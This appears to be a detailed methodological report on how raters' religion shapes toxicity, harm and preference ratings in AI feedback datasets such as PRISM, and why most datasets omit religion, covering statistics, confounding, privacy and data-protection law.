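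The predictor had an F1 score of 0.645, compared with 0.486 for a model that used only the text. F1 combines the share of "toxic" predictions that were right with the share of toxic labels the predictor found, and a perfect score is 1. The text-only model had learned from majority labels and the full model from individual labels, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the attributes. The improvement was also smaller when RoBERTa, a different language model, was used to represent the text. The text-only score was then 0.613, and the full model's was again 0.645.

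Religious importance was only one of several attributes in the predictor, and Zhang and Çöltekin did not test the effect of removing it alone. They did examine each rater's 50 nearest neighbours in the abstract space. On average, 88% of these neighbours matched the rater on religious importance, against 51% expected by chance. Measured as a share of the possible improvement over chance, religious importance ranks first at 0.76, ahead of education at 0.60. The ratio of observed to chance matches is lower for religious importance (1.74) than for education (2.86), but comparing these ratios is misleading because the maximum was about 2 for religious importance and 4 for education.

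Even so, the clustering is weak evidence that religion influences ratings. The predictor calculated each rater's position from the rater's attributes, so people with similar attributes would be close together even before training. Comparing the trained space with an untrained version of it would be a better test.

The predictor appeared to work better for religious raters, with an F1 score of 0.702 for those who called religion very important and 0.554 for those who called it not important. But F1 tends to rise when a group uses the "toxic" label more often, as religious raters do. Labeling every comment toxic would give an F1 of 0.52 for a group that marks 35% of comments as toxic and 0.67 for one that marks 50%. Some or all of the difference may therefore come from how often the groups used the label.

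### Attributes as a substitute for identity

Knowing raters' religion can also make a predictor more accurate without it learning anything about religious people in general. If only one rater in the data is a 62-year-old Buddhist woman with a doctorate, those attributes identify her. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in *Beyond Demographics* by training the language model Llama 3 to predict individual ratings in five datasets, including ratings of the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the safety of conversations with AI systems.

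The model received the text alone, the text with the rater's age, gender, race and education, or the text with a unique identifier for the rater. When the model had already seen other ratings by the same people, the four attributes improved its predictions, but the identifier improved them far more. Adding the attributes to the identifier did not improve predictions substantially further. For raters who were new to the model, neither attributes nor identifiers helped noticeably.

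To find out why attributes had helped with familiar raters, Orlikowski and colleagues compared raters with a unique combination of attributes to raters who shared a common one. Nearly all the improvement was for raters with unique combinations, so the model had mostly learned the habits of individuals.

The study did not include religion, so it can't show that religion is useless for prediction. But it suggests that adding religion to the profiles could improve predictions for raters seen in training even if religion had no connection with their ratings, because more raters would have unique profiles. Zhang and Çöltekin's results may have a similar problem. They trained and tested on separate comments, but judging by their counts, about two thirds of the raters in the test had also supplied training labels.

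Zhang and Çöltekin argue that combinations of attributes are informative where single attributes are not, and that an earlier study of the same toxicity data found no benefit because of how its model was built. Orlikowski and colleagues used combinations too and still found almost no benefit for new raters, though with different data and fewer attributes. A direct test would train two versions of a predictor and try both on new raters:

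Gain from religion = F1(text and all attributes) − F1(text and all attributes except religion)

The gain could be close to zero even if religious raters are stricter. With the odds ratio from the 2021 survey, a 20% chance of a "toxic" label from non-religious raters corresponds to 31.5% from very religious ones, and the best prediction for both groups is "not toxic". Religion changes the prediction only for borderline comments, such as those with chances of 45% and 60%. A measure that scores the predicted probabilities would detect the difference in both cases.

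Developers could instead fit a model to each person's own ratings, without using religion at all. *PRISM-X*, the follow-up with 530 returning participants, studies this kind of personalised fine-tuning for both human and simulated users. Its sample is small for comparing religions. If the returning participants had the same religious make-up as the original group, only about 15 were Jewish and 11 were Muslim. Simulated users could enlarge the sample, but a simulated Muslim, like GPT-4o's imagined Christian, might not make the same choices as real people of that religion.

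## Separating religion from country, politics and the use of the rating scale

In the audit by Li, Fang and colleagues, Christian participants in PRISM scored chatbot answers 2.9 points higher on average than non-religious participants did. Religion might explain the gap, but so might participants' countries, their politics, how they use the rating slider, or chance. An analyst has to rule out these other explanations before attributing the gap to religion, and PRISM's data make that difficult.

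### Religion, country and politics

A confounder is a third factor that is correlated with both religion and ratings and can make religious groups appear to differ. Country is an obvious candidate. Suppose that people in country X give an average score of 70 and people in country Y give 60. Four fifths of the participants in X are Christian, compared with one fifth in Y, and the rest have no religion. Within each country, Christians and non-religious people give the same average score. If each country supplies the same number of participants, Christians will average 68 overall and non-religious participants 62. With this religious mix, a difference of just under five points between the countries would be enough to produce PRISM's gap.

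Religion and country overlap most among PRISM's Jewish participants. Kirk and colleagues report that 94% of the participants from the Middle East came from Israel and that 57% were Jewish. The region has only 50 participants, so about 28 of PRISM's 42 Jewish participants came from there. Their interest in the Israel–Palestine conflict could therefore reflect nationality rather than religion, since nonreligious Israelis had as much reason as religious ones to bring up the war in late 2023.

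Their regression includes both religion and region of birth, but it can separate the effect of being Jewish from that of being born in the Middle East only because the sample includes about 22 participants from the Middle East who did not call themselves Jewish and about 14 Jews from elsewhere. It also assumes that being Jewish makes the same difference in Israel as in Britain. For Christians, the adjustment for region may be too coarse, because it treats 313 people born in Europe as one group, although Poland is far more religious than Czechia.

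Religion can also be confounded with politics and age within a single country. In the United States, religious people tend to be older and more conservative than non-religious people. Kumar and colleagues adjusted for age and politics in their toxicity survey, so these factors are unlikely to explain all of the difference they found. However, adjusting for broad political categories can leave some confounding if, for example, religious conservatives are further to the right than non-religious ones. PRISM's survey recorded age but not politics, so an analyst could not adjust for politics at all.

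The size of the resulting error is easy to calculate:

False religious gap = effect of politics × difference in political make-up

If conservatives scored answers about abortion 10 points lower than other people did, and 60% of Christians but 30% of non-religious people were conservative, Christians would score those answers 3 points lower on average than non-religious people, even if religion had no effect. Recruiting more people of the same kind would not remove this gap, because a larger sample would only measure it more precisely.

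### How large a gap PRISM could detect

Sample size does matter for ruling out luck. A common standard is 80% power, which means that a study has an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference if there is a real one of a given size. For two groups with n₁ and n₂ members, the smallest gap that meets this standard is approximately:

Detectable gap = 2.8 × SD × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

SD is the standard deviation of people's average scores. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the usual threshold for significance, and 0.84, the extra margin needed for 80% power. The table uses an illustrative SD of 15 points, which doesn't come from PRISM.

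| Group compared with the 851 people with no affiliation | Members | Detectable gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Christians | 487 | 2.4 |
| Jews | 42 | 6.6 |
| Muslims | 31 | 7.7 |
| Hindus | 5 | 18.8 |

If the assumption is roughly right, PRISM has enough Christians to detect a gap of 2.9 points, and that gap is unlikely to be due to chance. A gap of the same size between Muslims and people with no affiliation would probably go undetected. Adding more people with no affiliation would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would lower the 7.7 points only to 7.5.

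A significant result from a very small group would also be misleading. With 31 Muslims, an observed gap has to reach about 5.4 points to be significant. If the real gap were 3 points, the study would have about a 19% chance of a significant result, and nearly every such result would overstate the gap by at least 79%.

Gaps between religious groups are harder to detect on the subjects where religion seems most likely to matter. PRISM's participants held an average of 5.7 conversations each, and 5.5% of conversations were about religion. At those rates, the 31 Muslims would supply about ten conversations on religion and the people with no affiliation about 270. An average from a single conversation is also less precise, because it usually includes only four opening scores, while a participant's overall average includes about 49 scores. If single scores varied around a person's own average by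 30 points, the SD of these four-score averages would be about 21, and the smallest detectable gap would be about 19 points.

Controlling for confounders makes the groups even smaller. Comparing 100 Christians with 100 non-religious people in one country removes differences between countries, but raises the smallest detectable gap to 5.9 points. PRISM's 2.9-point gap can therefore be detected in the whole sample, where country may explain it, but not reliably in most single countries.

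### High scorers and low scorers

Two people can prefer the same chatbot answers and still score them very differently. Suppose Ana scores three answers 95, 90 and 85, while Ben scores them 55, 50 and 45. They rank the answers in the same order, with the same gaps between them, but Ana scores each one 40 points higher. If people like Ana were more common among Christians, perhaps because they thought low scores were impolite, Christians would have a higher average score even if they preferred the same answers as everyone else.

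Kirk and colleagues write that, in hindsight, it might have been wiser to make participants rank the answers, or to collect both rankings and scores. An analyst who has only scores can normalise them:

Normalised score = (score − person's average) / person's standard deviation

Ana's and Ben's normalised scores are identical, at 1.2, 0 and −1.2. The method works here because the 40 points reflected only a habit. But a low average can also reflect dissatisfaction with the answers. A devout woman might score everyday answers at 70 but answers about her faith at 30, because they treat it as a hobby. If all her conversations were about her faith, normalising would set her average to zero, the same as for a participant who was content with every answer, and the data would no longer show her dissatisfaction.

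A mixture of subjects preserves part of it. If a share s of someone's ratings concern religion and d is the number of points by which that person marks those answers down, subtracting the personal average has two effects:

Remaining gap on religion = d × (1 − s)

False gap on everything else = d × s

If one in six of the woman's conversations is about religion and she rates those 40 points lower than the rest, subtracting each participant's average rating reduces the gap between her and a contented participant on religion from 40 points to 33. It also makes her appear to like recipes about 7 points more than the contented participant does, although both scored them at 70.

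Dividing by the standard deviation then removes the strength of the complaint. If the woman scored five conversations at 70 and a sixth at 30, the sixth score would become −2.24, and the result would be the same if she had scored it at 60. Normalising also sets the average score for every person, and therefore for every religion, to zero, so normalised data can't show whether one group is less satisfied overall.

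A better method is to have everyone also rate some neutral answers, such as directions to a train station, where religion should make no difference, and to measure each person's other scores relative to those. The woman's scores for answers about faith would then be 40 points below her scores for neutral ones, and Ana's tendency to give high scores would cancel out. This works only if religion doesn't affect how people rate the neutral answers.

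Raters may also understand the question differently. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "helpful", which one person takes to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Similarly, a believer might count damage to somebody's faith as "harm" while an atheist thinks only of injury. Asking the same question twice would not reveal the difference, because each could apply their own meaning consistently. Researchers can look for it by checking whether believers and non-believers who give similar ratings overall still differ on particular items.

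### Inconsistent raters

Some ratings may not express a stable opinion. One PRISM participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a person scored identical answers from the same model at least 15 points apart. They selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the cases do not show how common it is.

The researchers then examined the harm ratings in PluriHarms. They sorted its 150 requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each rater and theme:

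Inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected in random sets of that rater's scores

A ratio of 1 means that a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated requests. Raters with ratios below the median gave harm scores 13.2 points higher, on average, than those above it. Removing the more inconsistent raters therefore reduces noise but also makes the remaining group stricter.

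Ghafouri and colleagues simulated the effect of filtering out inconsistent raters by repeatedly drawing five raters and recording whether most of them scored a request above 50. They report that filtering flipped the majority label on 18.6% of requests. In their appendix, 17 labels changed when they drew only from the more consistent raters, and 11 changed when they drew only from the less consistent ones. Together these are 18.7% of the 150 requests, so the reported 18.6% may combine both comparisons. The 17 changes from filtering alone are 11.3% of requests, which is still substantial.

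Whether such a filter would remove one religious group more than another depends partly on whether religious raters are less consistent. In PluriHarms, the importance of religion did not predict the inconsistency ratio in a model of 97 raters. The coefficient was 0.010 for each step on the importance scale, with a standard error of 0.016 and a 95% interval from about −0.02 to 0.04. The standard deviation between raters was only about 0.09, so over several steps the interval allows a sizeable imbalance in either direction. The model did not include affiliation, so it can't show whether a filter would remove more Muslims than Christians.

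Differences in strictness could also make a consistency filter remove more non-religious raters than religious ones. Religious raters were stricter than others in the 2021 toxicity survey, and stricter raters in PluriHarms had lower inconsistency ratios, with a correlation of −0.65. The published test statistics imply that raters' average harm scores in PluriHarms had a standard deviation of about 14. If religious raters were 5 points stricter and the same correlation applied, a filter that kept the half of raters with the lowest inconsistency ratios would keep about 55% of religious raters and 45% of an equally large non-religious group. A filter based on agreement with the crowd, such as Mishra and colleagues' metric, could instead remove more religious raters.

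The ratio may also count against raters who make distinctions. A religious rater who objects to requests for pornography but not for sex education would give widely spread scores within a theme on sexual content, even though they were applying a consistent principle. Asking people to rate the same item twice is a fairer test. A developer who filters raters could also report how many people of each religion remain.

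### What a multilevel model does

A multilevel model is a regression that separates variation between items, between individual raters and between groups of raters. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, used such models to test whether people from different cultures judge safety differently. They started with a model that ignores groups:

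H(i,j) = β₀ + u(i) + v(j) + ε(i,j)

H(i,j) is the rating that rater i gives to item j, and β₀ is the overall average. The term u(i) is the rater's tendency to give high or low scores, v(j) is the item's tendency to receive them, and ε(i,j) is the remainder. For example, if β₀ is 60, u(i) is 8 for a generous rater, v(j) is −15 for a poor answer and ε(i,j) is 2, the rating is 60 + 8 − 15 + 2 = 55.

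They then added characteristics of the raters, in separate models:

Demographics: H(i,j) = β₀ + ethnicity(i) + age(i) + gender(i) + u(i) + v(j) + ε(i,j)

Culture: H(i,j) = β₀ + zone(i) + u(i) + v(j) + ε(i,j)

Both: H(i,j) = β₀ + zone(i) + ethnicity(i) + age(i) + gender(i) + u(i) + v(j) + ε(i,j)

A zone is a group of countries with similar values. In a final model, the researchers added terms such as zone × age so that the effects of ethnicity, age and gender could differ between zones. For yes-or-no ratings, they used a logistic version of the same models.

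They compared pairs of models using a likelihood ratio test, which shows whether the larger model fits the ratings better than chance would explain. They also reported the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which falls as the fit improves and rises with each added term, so a lower AIC means that the new terms improve the fit enough to justify adding them. Their third measure was the fall in rater variance. If adding zones reduced the variance of u from 100 to 95, zones would account for 5% of the variance between raters.

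Saakyan and colleagues searched 1,062 records and found only eight datasets with both demographic and geographic information about raters. The table shows the effect, in each dataset, of adding zones to their model, which already included demographics.

| Dataset | What raters judged | Raters (approx.) | p-value | Change in AIC | Change in rater variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in AI-generated images | 379 | < 0.001 | −41.2 | −18.5% |
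| DICES-990 | Safety of chatbot conversations | 119 | 0.005 | −5.9 | −6.5% |
| D3 | Offensiveness of texts | 4,300 | < 0.001 | −179.9 | −4.8% |
| Severity | Severity of harmful topics | 1,400 | < 0.001 | −41.0 | −3.2% |
| NLPositionality | Hate speech | 505 | 0.271 | +3.6 | −2.1% |
| CREHate | Toxicity of texts | 1,000 | 0.008 | −5.1 | −1.1% |
| PRISM | Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,300 | 0.012 | −4.0 | −1.1% |
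| DIVE | Safety of AI-generated images | 636 | 0.581 | +8.4 | +0.3% |

Zones improved the predictions in six of the eight datasets, so a study of religion that ignores country could attribute differences between countries to religion. The effects are small, however, with rater variance falling by an average of 4.6%, or 2.7% without CulturalFrames. In CulturalFrames, raters from each culture judged their own set of images, so differences between the images could account for part of the result. PRISM has a similar limitation. Each participant judged only their own conversations, so the model cannot separate v(j) from ε(i,j).

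Adjusting for raters' other characteristics can change whether an effect is significant. In DIVE, zones significantly predicted ratings when they were the only characteristic in the model (p = 0.003), but not when the model also included ethnicity, age and gender. An apparent effect of religion could disappear in the same way. The reverse happened in CREHate, where zones had no significant effect until the model included demographics.

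The final model, with different demographic effects in each zone, was a significant improvement only in D3. D3 was the largest dataset, with about 153,000 ratings, and the only one with age and gender balanced within each zone. Testing whether being Muslim affects ratings differently in Britain and Indonesia would require a sample at least as carefully balanced.

None of the models includes religion, but it would be simple to add. Its coefficient would compare believers with non-believers of the same zone, age, gender and ethnicity. The u(i) term would absorb most of the effect of individual habits like Ana's, while a difference shared by a whole religion would stay in the religion coefficient, which avoids the worst fault of normalising. The coefficient would still include any shared habit of scoring generously, so the most informative term would be religion × topic. If Christians scored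 recipes 3 points higher than non-religious people but answers about God 9 points lower, this term would be −12, which a general habit of scoring high could not explain.

### Cultural zones as a stand-in for religion

The zones come from the World Values Survey. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found that two dimensions account for over 70% of the differences between countries in the survey's results. The first, which Zhang and colleagues also used, runs from traditional, more religious values to secular ones. The second runs from survival values, which stress security, to self-expression values. Saakyan and colleagues used the two dimensions to divide countries into four quadrants, one of which combines traditional and self-expression values.

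They then looked for items that only one quadrant would consider unsafe by estimating the probability that a majority of people in each quadrant would object. If k of n raters objected and every rate of objection was equally likely beforehand, the true rate follows a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution. One comment in D3 asked how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church would need to "wise up". All five raters from traditional, self-expression countries found it offensive, and none of the eight from secular, self-expression countries did. The probability of a majority objecting is therefore 1 − 0.5⁶, or 98%, in the first group and 0.5⁹, or 0.2%, in the second.

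In most of the datasets, about 10% of items met the definition, but only about 3% did when the researchers raised the required probability from 0.5 to 0.7. In DIVE, DICES-990 and D3 together, only a traditional quadrant objected to 73% of these items, which agrees with the finding that religious raters in the United States are stricter. But in CREHate the figure was only 28%, partly because the analysis included only one of the two traditional quadrants. All the raters in DICES-990 lived in the United States or India, so the comparison can't separate traditional values from other differences between those countries.

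The larger problem is that the traditional–secular dimension describes countries rather than individuals. Saakyan and colleagues assigned each rater to a zone or quadrant by country, preferably the one where the rater was born or had lived longest. A practising Catholic from Prague therefore receives the same value as an atheist from Prague. Saakyan and colleagues warn against the ecological fallacy, which is drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages.

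A country's average rating can be far from the ratings its believers give. Suppose believers everywhere rate the harm of a joke about a prophet at 80 and non-believers rate it at 40. The average is 48 in a secular country where 20% of people are believers, and 72 in a traditional country where 80% are. A believer in the secular country is 32 points from the national average but only 8 points from the traditional country's. If a developer recruited raters from both countries to represent religious and secular opinion, the 24-point gap between the averages would understate the 40-point gap between believers and non-believers.

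The averages could also differ when believers and non-believers in the same country agree. If a country punishes blasphemy, its atheists may rate the joke as harmful because a user could go to prison for sharing it. An analyst can separate the two patterns only with each person's religion as well as the country's:

score = a + W × (person's religiosity − country's average religiosity) + B × (country's average religiosity)

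W is the difference associated with being more religious than one's compatriots, and B is the difference associated with living in a more religious country. Cultural zones can provide evidence only about B. W and B are equal in the example with believers at 80 and non-believers at 40, while in the blasphemy law example W is zero and B is large. They could also have opposite signs, for example if members of a religious minority were more tolerant of jokes about religion than everyone around them.

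### A study that could isolate religion

A study designed to measure W would balance its raters and have them all rate the same items. Saakyan and colleagues note that none of the eight datasets balanced its raters on both culture and demographics, and they recommend recruiting by cultural quadrant as well as by age, gender and ethnicity. To separate religion from country, the study would also need quotas for each religion within each country. Nigeria, for example, has many Christians and many Muslims, who could rate the same answers while living under the same national government.

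Such a study would not have to be larger than PRISM. With an SD of 15, detecting a 5-point gap between two groups in one country takes about 141 people per group. Three religious groups in each of three countries would require about 1,270 people, fewer than the 1,396 who held conversations in PRISM. But recruitment would be harder. Kirk and colleagues searched Prolific for fluent English speakers living in their country of birth, and all 6,584 they found in Africa were in South Africa. A study that included Nigeria would need another way to find participants.

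The survey should ask separately which religion people belong to and how important religion is to them, and it should put the second question to people with no affiliation too. It should also record age and politics. A suitable model would be:

H(i,j) = β₀ + country(i) + affiliation(i) + importance(i) + age(i) + politics(i) + topic(j) + [affiliation(i) × topic(j)] + [importance(i) × topic(j)] + u(i) + v(j) + ε(i,j)

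The terms in square brackets would show whether religious differences are larger for answers about God, sex or abortion than for neutral answers. Because religion may shape people's politics, the analyst should fit the model with and without politics and report both results.

The choice of items matters as much as the choice of raters. Saakyan and colleagues trained a language model to pick out culturally sensitive texts. Its F1 score was 0.72, compared with about 0.67 for labelling every text as sensitive. This is a modest improvement, so researchers would still have to choose most of the religious items themselves. They should also repeat some items to measure each rater's consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, at least 20 items apart, with 15 to 20 repeats per rater. At 5%, each rater would need to judge at least 300 different items to reach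 15 repeats.

Even this design can't assign people to a religion at random, so believers and non-believers could still differ in ways the researchers haven't measured. Researchers can, however, randomise the answers. They could write two versions of advice on grief, identical except that one suggests prayer, and show each rater one version chosen at random. If believers gave the version with prayer higher scores than the other version, and non-believers gave it lower scores, the researchers would know that the suggestion of prayer had caused the difference.

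## Why most datasets leave religion out

Most projects that collect ratings don't ask raters about their religion, so they can't isolate it from other traits. Possible reasons include data protection law, the risk of exposing raters, vendors' practices, the small size of some religious groups, and habit. Dataset authors who explain their choice of questions usually discuss demographic data in general, so most explanations for the absence of religion are inferences.

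### How common the omission is

Kirk and colleagues compared PRISM with five early feedback studies from three developers: two led by Stiennon (2020) and Ouyang (2022) at OpenAI, two led by Bai and Ganguli (both 2022) at Anthropic, and one led by Glaese (2022) at DeepMind. The comparison includes sexual orientation, which PRISM itself did not record, so the most likely reason it omits religion is that none of the five studies had published figures on it.

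The table below shows how many of these five studies have figures for each attribute in that comparison. It also covers the eight safety datasets that Saakyan and colleagues reviewed, using the attributes in their main comparison. The second column marks special category data, which has extra protection under European and British law.

| Attribute | Special category data? | Early feedback studies (of 5) | Safety datasets (of 8) |
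|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | No | 5 | 8 |
| Age | No | 5 | 8 |
| Education | No | 5 | 5 |
| Ethnicity | Yes | 5 | 6 |
| Sexual orientation | Yes | 3 | 1 |
| Religion | Yes | 0 | 0 listed, though PRISM records it |

A secondary list of a dataset's demographic fields can't prove that the dataset has no religion field. PRISM records religion, but Saakyan and colleagues list only its fields for age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and marital status. Zhang and Çöltekin likewise leave religion out of their list for the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, although Giorgi and colleagues analysed the religion of its raters. These omissions suggest that researchers sometimes overlook religion even when a dataset records it.

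Descriptions of individual datasets also leave religion out of the rater attributes they list. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes safety ratings of chatbot conversations and lists the raters' gender, race or ethnicity, and age group. A companion paper, *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), adds that the raters' survey also covered sexual orientation and education. For DIVE, a set of safety ratings of AI-generated images, Saakyan and colleagues list age, gender and ethnicity. POPQUORN contains 45,000 annotations of online comments, emails and reading questions by 1,484 people. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) lists age, education, gender, occupation and race as the rater attributes in POPQUORN's politeness and offensiveness ratings.

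These projects at least described their raters. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023), which introduced POPQUORN, cites a review in which only 12 of 63 datasets on offensive language gave detailed information about raters. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) reports that researchers often publish only combined labels or leave out raters' characteristics. Religion is therefore often missing because researchers published little about their raters at all. This does not explain why some researchers asked about age, race and education but not religion.

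### Data protection law

Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing several kinds of personal data, including data about religious beliefs, ethnic origin, political opinions, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Britain has kept nearly the same rules since leaving the EU.

The two most relevant exceptions cover consent and scientific research. A person can explicitly consent to the use of their data for specified purposes. Researchers can also process the data without such consent if their research requires it, EU or national law provides a basis, and they adopt safeguards such as replacing names with codes. A university studying disagreement could probably rely on the research exception more easily than a company training a commercial chatbot.

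Complying with the GDPR takes work because people can withdraw their consent at any time, but nobody can recall every copy of a public dataset. PRISM's consent form gave participants 14 days to withdraw their data from the study. Its terms of use separately provide for removing a participant's entries from the official files on request, within 30 days of confirming the requester's identity.

PRISM also shows that the law does not rule out a religion question. Kirk and colleagues got approval from a University of Oxford ethics committee and informed consent from participants, and published the answers. The law may have discouraged other researchers, but this is an inference, and the table is evidence against it as the main explanation. Ethnicity has the same legal status as religion, yet all five early studies and six of the eight safety datasets recorded it.

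The locations of the early studies further weaken the legal explanation. According to Kirk and colleagues, every rater in Glaese's study lived in the United Kingdom, where these rules apply, yet the study reported ethnicity and sexual orientation for 533 people. Bai's and Ganguli's raters all lived in the United States, where European law would have been much less of an obstacle, but there are no figures on their religion either.

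### Finding a person in the data

Religion can help somebody find a rater in a public dataset, and it is also something they might learn once they have found the rater. A rough calculation shows the first effect:

Expected matches = N × s₁ × s₂ × s₃

N is the number of participants in a country, and each s is the share of people with a particular trait. PRISM had 340 participants in the United Kingdom. About 30% of the whole sample were aged 25 to 34 and 48% were women, so about 49 of the UK participants should be women of that age. Around 25 of them would be non-religious, but only one would be Muslim. This assumes that the traits are unrelated and that the UK participants resemble the full sample.

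An intruder who found only one match in a dataset would still need to know that a particular woman took part, or recognise her from something she wrote, because Britain has many Muslim women in that age group. A former colleague might manage this, and could then read her conversations about her marriage or her doubts about God. Some participants are the only match even without their religion, since PRISM's table of birthplaces includes 23 countries with one participant each.

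Kirk and colleagues told participants in the consent form that their gender, age, nationality, religion and short written answers could identify them. They used software to search for contact details, then checked by hand the 167 flagged passages that participants had written, and found none. But a search for telephone numbers and email addresses would miss a remark such as "I'm the only Sikh teacher at my school". The terms of use forbid attempts to identify participants, which may deter honest researchers, but others could ignore them.

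When a team of raters is small, even published totals can reveal a member's religion. *Annotator in the Loop* (2024) reports the characteristics of seven raters, including religion, sexual orientation, income and household size. All seven lived alone, so anyone who knows that a person took part can tell that they lived alone. The three members of ToxiREX's Turkish team were all Muslim, so knowing that someone was on that team reveals their religion.

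Privacy has the best support of the proposed explanations, because researchers have given it as a reason to collect less data. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) warns against extensive demographic questions, particularly about traits that lead to discrimination in some places. Its example is sexual orientation, but religion fits equally well. However, privacy does not explain why three of the early feedback studies apparently asked about sexual orientation but not religion.

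### Employers, platforms and census quotas

Many raters work for a developer or a vendor, and these employers have reasons not to ask about religion. American and EU law forbid employers to discriminate by religion, and a record of workers' religions could become evidence in a discrimination dispute. European regulators also doubt that employees are free to refuse when an employer asks for consent to collect such data.

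These concerns may have kept religion out of rating projects, but this is an inference, and the evidence is mixed. The DICES raters were paid contractors, according to *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, and their optional survey asked about sexual orientation, which EU employment law covers along with religion. The paper cites "global privacy concerns" as its reason for withholding details such as pay, not for its choice of questions. Vendors' practices also differ, since the Indian vendor for Parrish and colleagues had religion on its rosters and the Singaporean vendor did not collect it.

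Researchers who recruit through a platform use its quotas. Prolific offers samples that match the American population on sex, age and race, and Pei and Jurgens note that it takes its categories from questions in the US census. The census doesn't ask about religion, and a 1976 law forbids the government to compel anyone to disclose their religious beliefs in the census. Researchers who want a sample with the right shares of Catholics and atheists therefore need another source of population figures, such as a large private survey.

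This explanation of sampling is well documented, but it doesn't fully account for the choice of quotas. The census in England and Wales has included a voluntary question on religion since 2001, yet the ready-made British sample that Kirk and colleagues used did not match the population on religion either. Surveys can also ask about traits they have no quotas for. Pei and Jurgens asked about education and occupation without using either to select people, and Kirk and colleagues did the same with religion.

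Recruitment platforms can help researchers find raters by religion. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) used Prolific's screening questions to recruit raters in Canada and the United States with and without lived experience relevant to three subjects, including religion. But five of the 12 people recruited as having no such experience with religion later reported having some, because the screening questions covered a narrower range of experience than the study's own question.

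### Categories and small groups

Religions are hard to sort into categories that work everywhere. A question that suits Texas, where the difference between Baptists and Catholics may matter, would be of little use in Japan, where a person may take part in both Shinto and Buddhist rituals without claiming membership of either. But this difficulty isn't a decisive reason to leave religion out, because surveys still ask about ethnicity, which was even harder to categorize in PRISM. Participants gave 264 distinct free-text answers about ethnicity, nearly twice as many as about religion, and the two people who checked the categories had four times as many disagreements to resolve.

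For the part of DICES with 350 conversations, Aroyo and colleagues wanted equal numbers of raters in 12 groups, combining three age groups with four racial or ethnic groups. They acknowledge that limiting the categories this way simplifies the population, but say it made recruitment easier and the analysis of overlapping groups less complex.

With 120 raters in 12 groups, each group has ten members. Dividing each group into four religious categories would create 48 groups, with an average of 2.5 members. Keeping ten in each would require 480 raters, and because every rater judged every conversation, the number of paid judgments would rise from 42,000 to 168,000. Some groups, such as young Asian Jews in the United States, would also be very hard to fill.

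This is a stated reason for not balancing a sample by religion, but it doesn't explain why a survey would leave the question out. Asking 1,500 people a ten-second question would cost less than £40 at PRISM's rate of £9 an hour. Small groups limit what an analyst can conclude, but researchers still record other minorities. PRISM, for example, had 21 non-binary participants, fewer than its 31 Muslims.

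### A research tradition built on race and gender

Most research on raters' backgrounds began with traits other than religion. The studies that Aroyo and colleagues review concern African American English, African American and LGBTQ raters, first language, age and education. One part of *Annotators with Attitudes* collected six ratings of each post, two each from white conservatives, white liberals and Black raters. That comparison would have been hard to plan without earlier evidence that race and politics affect toxicity ratings.

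When researchers have tried to include more people, they have often added answer options to the usual demographic questions rather than new questions, such as one about religion. *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (2022) gave its raters an optional survey about gender, ethnicity and age. It criticised earlier surveys for excluding non-binary and Native American people and included options for both, who made up 0.7% and 2.1% of respondents. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a guide to documenting how people label data, argues that raters' social and cultural backgrounds affect how they interpret a task, but its examples of who does this work are about gender. It reports that over 60% of American annotators are women, while in most countries the majority are men.

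Later research tends to keep the same list. To compare several datasets, Orlikowski and colleagues identified the most common attributes in each and converted them to a shared format. This is a sensible way to make results comparable, but it leaves out any question that only one dataset includes. Researchers designing a new survey also have a reason to copy the common questions, so they can compare their results with earlier ones.

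*Demographic Prompting at Scale* uses five datasets with information about the people who produced the labels, and two of them include religion. One is the toxicity dataset of Kumar and colleagues. The other comes from outside this tradition. It is a 1994 collection of participants' descriptions of emotional experiences, gathered by Scherer and Wallbott, psychologists who studied emotion across countries. They recorded each participant's religion along with country, field of study and both parents' occupations.

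Habit fits the evidence better than law does, because it can explain why religion is missing in countries with different rules and why researchers collect other equally sensitive information. This is still an inference, since researchers rarely record why they didn't ask something. *Healthsheet* (2022), a template for documenting health datasets, includes a question about whether a regulation prevented developers from collecting demographic information, if the dataset has none. If developers answered that question separately for religion, it would remove much of the guesswork.

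### The case for leaving religion out

The most serious of the good arguments for keeping religion out of a dataset is raters' safety. In countries that punish blasphemy or leaving Islam, a rater could go to prison, or worse, if a file links them to the answer "atheist". Converts and members of religious minorities may face violence from neighbours or relatives, even where the law protects them. A rating dataset can also reveal more than a membership list. For example, it may show that someone from a devout family gave a high score to an answer denying that God exists.

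Recording religion could also encourage stereotyping. A developer might use the field to build a "Muslim mode" that treats an average as a description of every Muslim. An average can be a poor guide to individuals. In PRISM, Christians' average score was 2.9 points higher than that of non-religious participants. If people's averages had a standard deviation of 15 points within each group, a randomly chosen Christian would score higher than a randomly chosen non-religious person only about 55% of the time, so knowing a participant's religion would barely help predict how that person scores chatbots.

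Finally, a religion field may suggest more precision than the answers justify. Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023) surveyed about 150 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*. Nearly 80% said they would answer a question untruthfully if they felt it violated their privacy. About 52% said that questions about age lead them to answer untruthfully, compared with 42% for gender and 32% for education. Some workers probably give untruthful answers about their religion too.

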